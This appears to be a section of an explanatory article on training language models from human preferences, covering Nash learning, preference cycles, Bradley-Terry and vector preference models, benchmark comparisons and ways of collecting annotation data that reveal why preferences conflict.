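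### Seeking a policy that no rival beats

In 2023, Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative called Nash learning from human feedback. Developers first train a preference model to predict how often people would choose each of two answers. They then train two language models against each other in a game, rewarding each for answers that people are predicted to prefer to the other's. At the Nash equilibrium, neither model can improve its win rate by changing how it answers, so no rival beats either one more than half the time on average.

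Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 80%. Any model that always gives the same answer loses to a rival that gives a different one. The equilibrium is to give A one-sixth of the time, B half the time and C one-third of the time:

| Rival always gives | Win rate of the mixture |
|---|---|
| A | 1/6 × 50% + 1/2 × 30% + 1/3 × 80% = 50% |
| B | 1/6 × 70% + 1/2 × 50% + 1/3 × 40% = 50% |
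| C | 1/6 × 20% + 1/2 × 60% + 1/3 × 50% = 50% |

When three answers form a cycle, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. B appears most often because C's lead over A is the largest margin.

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same choices ranks C first if annotators compare every pair equally often, because C wins 60% of its comparisons and A and B win 45% each. The model predicts that C will beat B 60% of the time, although annotators chose B over C 60% of the time. A language model trained on these scores, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model, would always answer C.

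### Should an assistant randomize?

Randomizing can be reasonable when people disagree about matters of taste or opinion. With Condorcet's three voters, offering each option a third of the time gives every voter their favourite equally often, though asking each voter what they like would make it possible to give them their favourite every time. Randomizing makes little sense if a cycle comes from annotators' mistakes. Someone who asks about a drug dose needs the correct dose, and varying the answer could be dangerous.

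The equilibrium also protects minorities only in some cases. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, when there is no penalty and there are no ties, the equilibrium mixes answers if and only if no single answer beats every other by a majority. If 51% of people prefer A to every alternative, the model always gives A, and the other 49% may never get the answer they want.

Small changes in the data can have large effects too. If A beat B only 51% of the time in the example, the mixture would contain 24% A, 73% B and 2% C. If A beat B 49% of the time, B would beat both alternatives and the model would give only B.

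Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, call the Nash objective pessimistic because it trains a model to do well against the worst possible opponent, which may not be the right goal for a model that answers questions. Their alternative doesn't require a ranking. A model starts from one answer and repeatedly moves to another at random, favouring answers that people prefer to the current one, until the proportions of the different answers settle.

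Penalizing drift from the starting model makes these methods much more alike. The next table shows their results on the same cycle, with preference measured in log-odds, a penalty strength of 1, and a starting model that gives each answer equally often. The method in the first row scores each answer by its average log-odds.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training | 27% | 28% | 45% |
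| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Markov chain | 28% | 32% | 40% |

All three give C most often, even though the cycle is strong. With a weaker penalty, reward-based training moves towards always giving C, while the Nash equilibrium moves towards a mixture close to the one above. Koriyama and Liang prove that the Nash and Markov methods give nearly the same result as reward-based training when the part of people's preferences that no score can represent is small. That part was small in the Arena votes that Xing analysed.

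*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes some newer methods that train one model to improve on another model's answer. When preferences form a cycle, there is always a more popular answer to move to, so repeated improvements can lead back to the first answer.

### A Nash method trained on ratings

Using a training method derived from Nash learning doesn't guarantee that the preference data contain cycles. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, a 2024 method. In each round, the model being trained wrote five answers to a prompt. GPT-4o rated these answers, and one it had written itself, from 0 to 6. The researchers paired highly rated answers with lower-rated ones and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation.

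The pairs for any one prompt were always transitive, because numerical ratings can't form a cycle and the researchers used different prompts for each round's new answers. Yet after three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, statistically adjusted for answer length, had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's from 6.8% to 18.4%.

In separate tests, Tsai and colleagues found that the gains depended on other parts of the method. Llama's win rate was 6 to 10 points lower when they removed GPT-4o's answers, stopped reusing pairs from earlier rounds, or discarded pairs won by one of the model's own answers. GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, so some of the improvement may reflect a bias toward answers like its own. Llama's answers also became about 70% longer, and Mistral's more than five times as long. Each result comes from a single training run.

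### Representing answers as vectors

A preference model that reads two answers together can represent a cycle, but comparing many answers this way is slow. Sixty-four answers form 2,016 pairs. The General Preference Model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, first released in 2024, instead reads each answer once and represents it as a vector. In the simplest version, each answer x has two numbers, a(x) and b(x), and the log-odds of choosing x over y are

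a(x)b(y) − b(x)a(y).

If b is the same for every answer, this reduces to a difference in scores, as in a Bradley-Terry model. If b varies, the model can represent cycles. For example, if A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, the formula gives log-odds of 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the first answer in each pair wins about 70% of the time. The full model uses more dimensions and adjusts their importance for each prompt. With enough dimensions, it can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds.

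Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness. Suppose a fourth answer is better than everything in the cycle. In two dimensions, an answer beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and three answers that form a cycle never fit into one half-circle. Extra dimensions help, but for any fixed number of them, some cycles leave no room for an answer that beats all the others. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score:

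log-odds of x over y = r(x) − r(y) + cyclic term.

The cyclic term has the same form as the General Preference Model. A high enough r lets the fourth answer beat the other three without changing their cycle.

This resembles the earlier split between a scorable part and a cyclic part, but the learned term isn't purely cyclic. It would be purely cyclic only if the answers' vectors averaged to zero. In one trained model, where every vector had length 1, the average was (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may therefore contain some of the ordinary ranking.

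### Do the gains come from cycles?

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four sets of artificial preference cycles. They created the cycles from a dataset that rates answers for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by switching criteria between comparisons. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on truthfulness, and C might beat A on helpfulness. Their model was 100% accurate, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley-Terry model.

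The researchers compare the Bradley-Terry model's performance to random guessing, but a model that gives each answer one score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, or 67%. Three of the Bradley-Terry model's four results were above 61%, close to that limit. The test shows that a model using vectors can learn cycles built into the data, but not that annotators' preferences contain cycles.

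On ordinary benchmarks, the gains have been less consistent. This table shows the best result for each type of model.

| Benchmark and model size | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2 billion parameters | 74.85% | 82.29% | – |
| RewardBench, 8 billion | 90.56% | 91.90% | – |
| RewardBench 2, 2 billion | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| RewardBench 2, 8 billion | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

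RewardBench mostly tests one pair of answers per prompt, so a model that gives each answer a single score could get every item right. Better handling of cycles therefore can't explain the seven-point gain. The extra dimensions may have made the smaller model easier to train. When Huang and colleagues ran the comparison on RewardBench 2, the General Preference Model's advantage almost disappeared.

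The hybrid model's gains are also small compared with the effects of minor design choices. Removing the limit on vector length raised one 8-billion-parameter version from 70.67% to 71.25%, above the best result in the table. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's results on equally good answers, where the 8-billion-parameter version scored 74.51%, compared with 73.53% for the Bradley-Terry model. All the scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be a single item.

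Real votes are a better test, and Bakshi and colleagues report that vector models of this kind "gain almost nothing out of sample" on Arena. A correction with four to six extra parameters predicted new votes better than models with hundreds of parameters, mostly because it accounted for ties. Bakshi and colleagues assigned vectors to whole AI models rather than to individual answers, so cycles among answers to a single prompt could still be more common.

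Vector models might still help to train better language models. Zhang and colleagues compared training with their model and with a Bradley-Terry model in 12 settings. Their model led to longer answers and a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval in all 12, but a higher length-adjusted win rate in only two. In one setting, the raw win rate after three rounds was 45.6% with their model and 42.1% with Bradley-Terry, but the length-adjusted rates were 36.1% and 40.0%. The judge's bias toward longer answers could explain much of the apparent gain.

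Huang and colleagues reached a length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% with a 2-billion-parameter hybrid model, but they gave the cyclic term little weight during training. It had no weight in the first round, 29% in the second and 42% in the third, while the ordinary score always had more than its normal weight. This schedule did 1.75 points better than giving both terms full weight throughout. The full-weight version still beat training with the Bradley-Terry and General Preference models, but the hybrid model's extra capacity could be responsible.

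A more direct test would train two language models with the same hybrid preference model, one using the full preference model and the other using only its best-fitting scores. If people preferred the first language model's answers to equally long answers from the second, the full preference model's handling of cycles would be a plausible reason.

### Collecting data that explain the conflict

None of these training methods can distinguish between cycles caused by mistakes, stable individual preferences and disagreement between people. Different data can separate these causes, but each type of added data reveals only some violations of the assumptions.

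| Addition | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person compares all three pairs from three answers | A cycle in that person's choices | Whether the cycle was a slip | Three labels per person |
| The same person answers again later | Slips, wavering and repeated cycles | Mistakes that she makes every time | Twice as many labels for repeated items |
| Separate options for "equally good" and "can't tell" | Indifference and lack of a clear preference | Differences that nobody notices | Fewer labels that pick a winner |
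| Several identified annotators per item | Stable disagreement and majority cycles | Mistakes that they all make | One extra label per person |
| A choice among all three answers, as well as the pairs | Context effects and violations of Luce's axiom | Whether a cycle was a slip | One extra choice, with more to read |

With three annotators, the first two additions take 18 labels for each set of three answers, because each person judges three pairs twice. Doing this for 1,000 prompts would take 18,000 labels, which is more realistic than covering a whole dataset. Three people are enough to show that individuals differ, but too few to measure a population's majority. Telling a 60% majority from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 200 people per pair.

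If each pair has only a few labels, developers can pool labels across many pairs. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) develops statistical tests that detect a cyclic component and suit different numbers of comparisons per pair. These tests can show that one score per option doesn't fit the labels, but developers need the other data in the table to find out why.

A tie option costs more than it seems to. At Arena's rates of ties and "both are bad" votes, developers would need about 56% more comparisons to get the same number of winners. But ties are useful for training as well as for diagnosis. In Davidson's model, which Bakshi and colleagues used, the chances that x wins, y wins or the vote is a tie are proportional to

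e^(d/2), e^(−d/2) and ν,

where d is the difference in scores and ν sets how common ties are. If d is 0.85 and ν is 1, x wins 48% of votes, y wins 21% and 31% are ties. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the decisive votes would say only that x wins 70%. Davidson's model still gives each option one score, so it can't represent cycles, but it doesn't have to treat missing preferences as random choices.

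Asking several people about each item is the most expensive addition if developers apply it everywhere. It is also the only addition in the table that protects against the main risk of cleaning, because it shows whether an unusual label is a mistake or a widely shared view. The labels need to identify the annotators so that developers can check whether the same people repeatedly disagree with the majority.

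Developers can also help annotators notice more. The Skywork team compared three ways for people to check labels, starting from a reward model that averaged 71.0% on their benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average to 71.4%. Adding guidance on what to look for raised it to 72.1%, and the full protocol, with search engines and AI tools, raised it to 74.2%. The same annotators worked under all three conditions, on different but similar sets of pairs.
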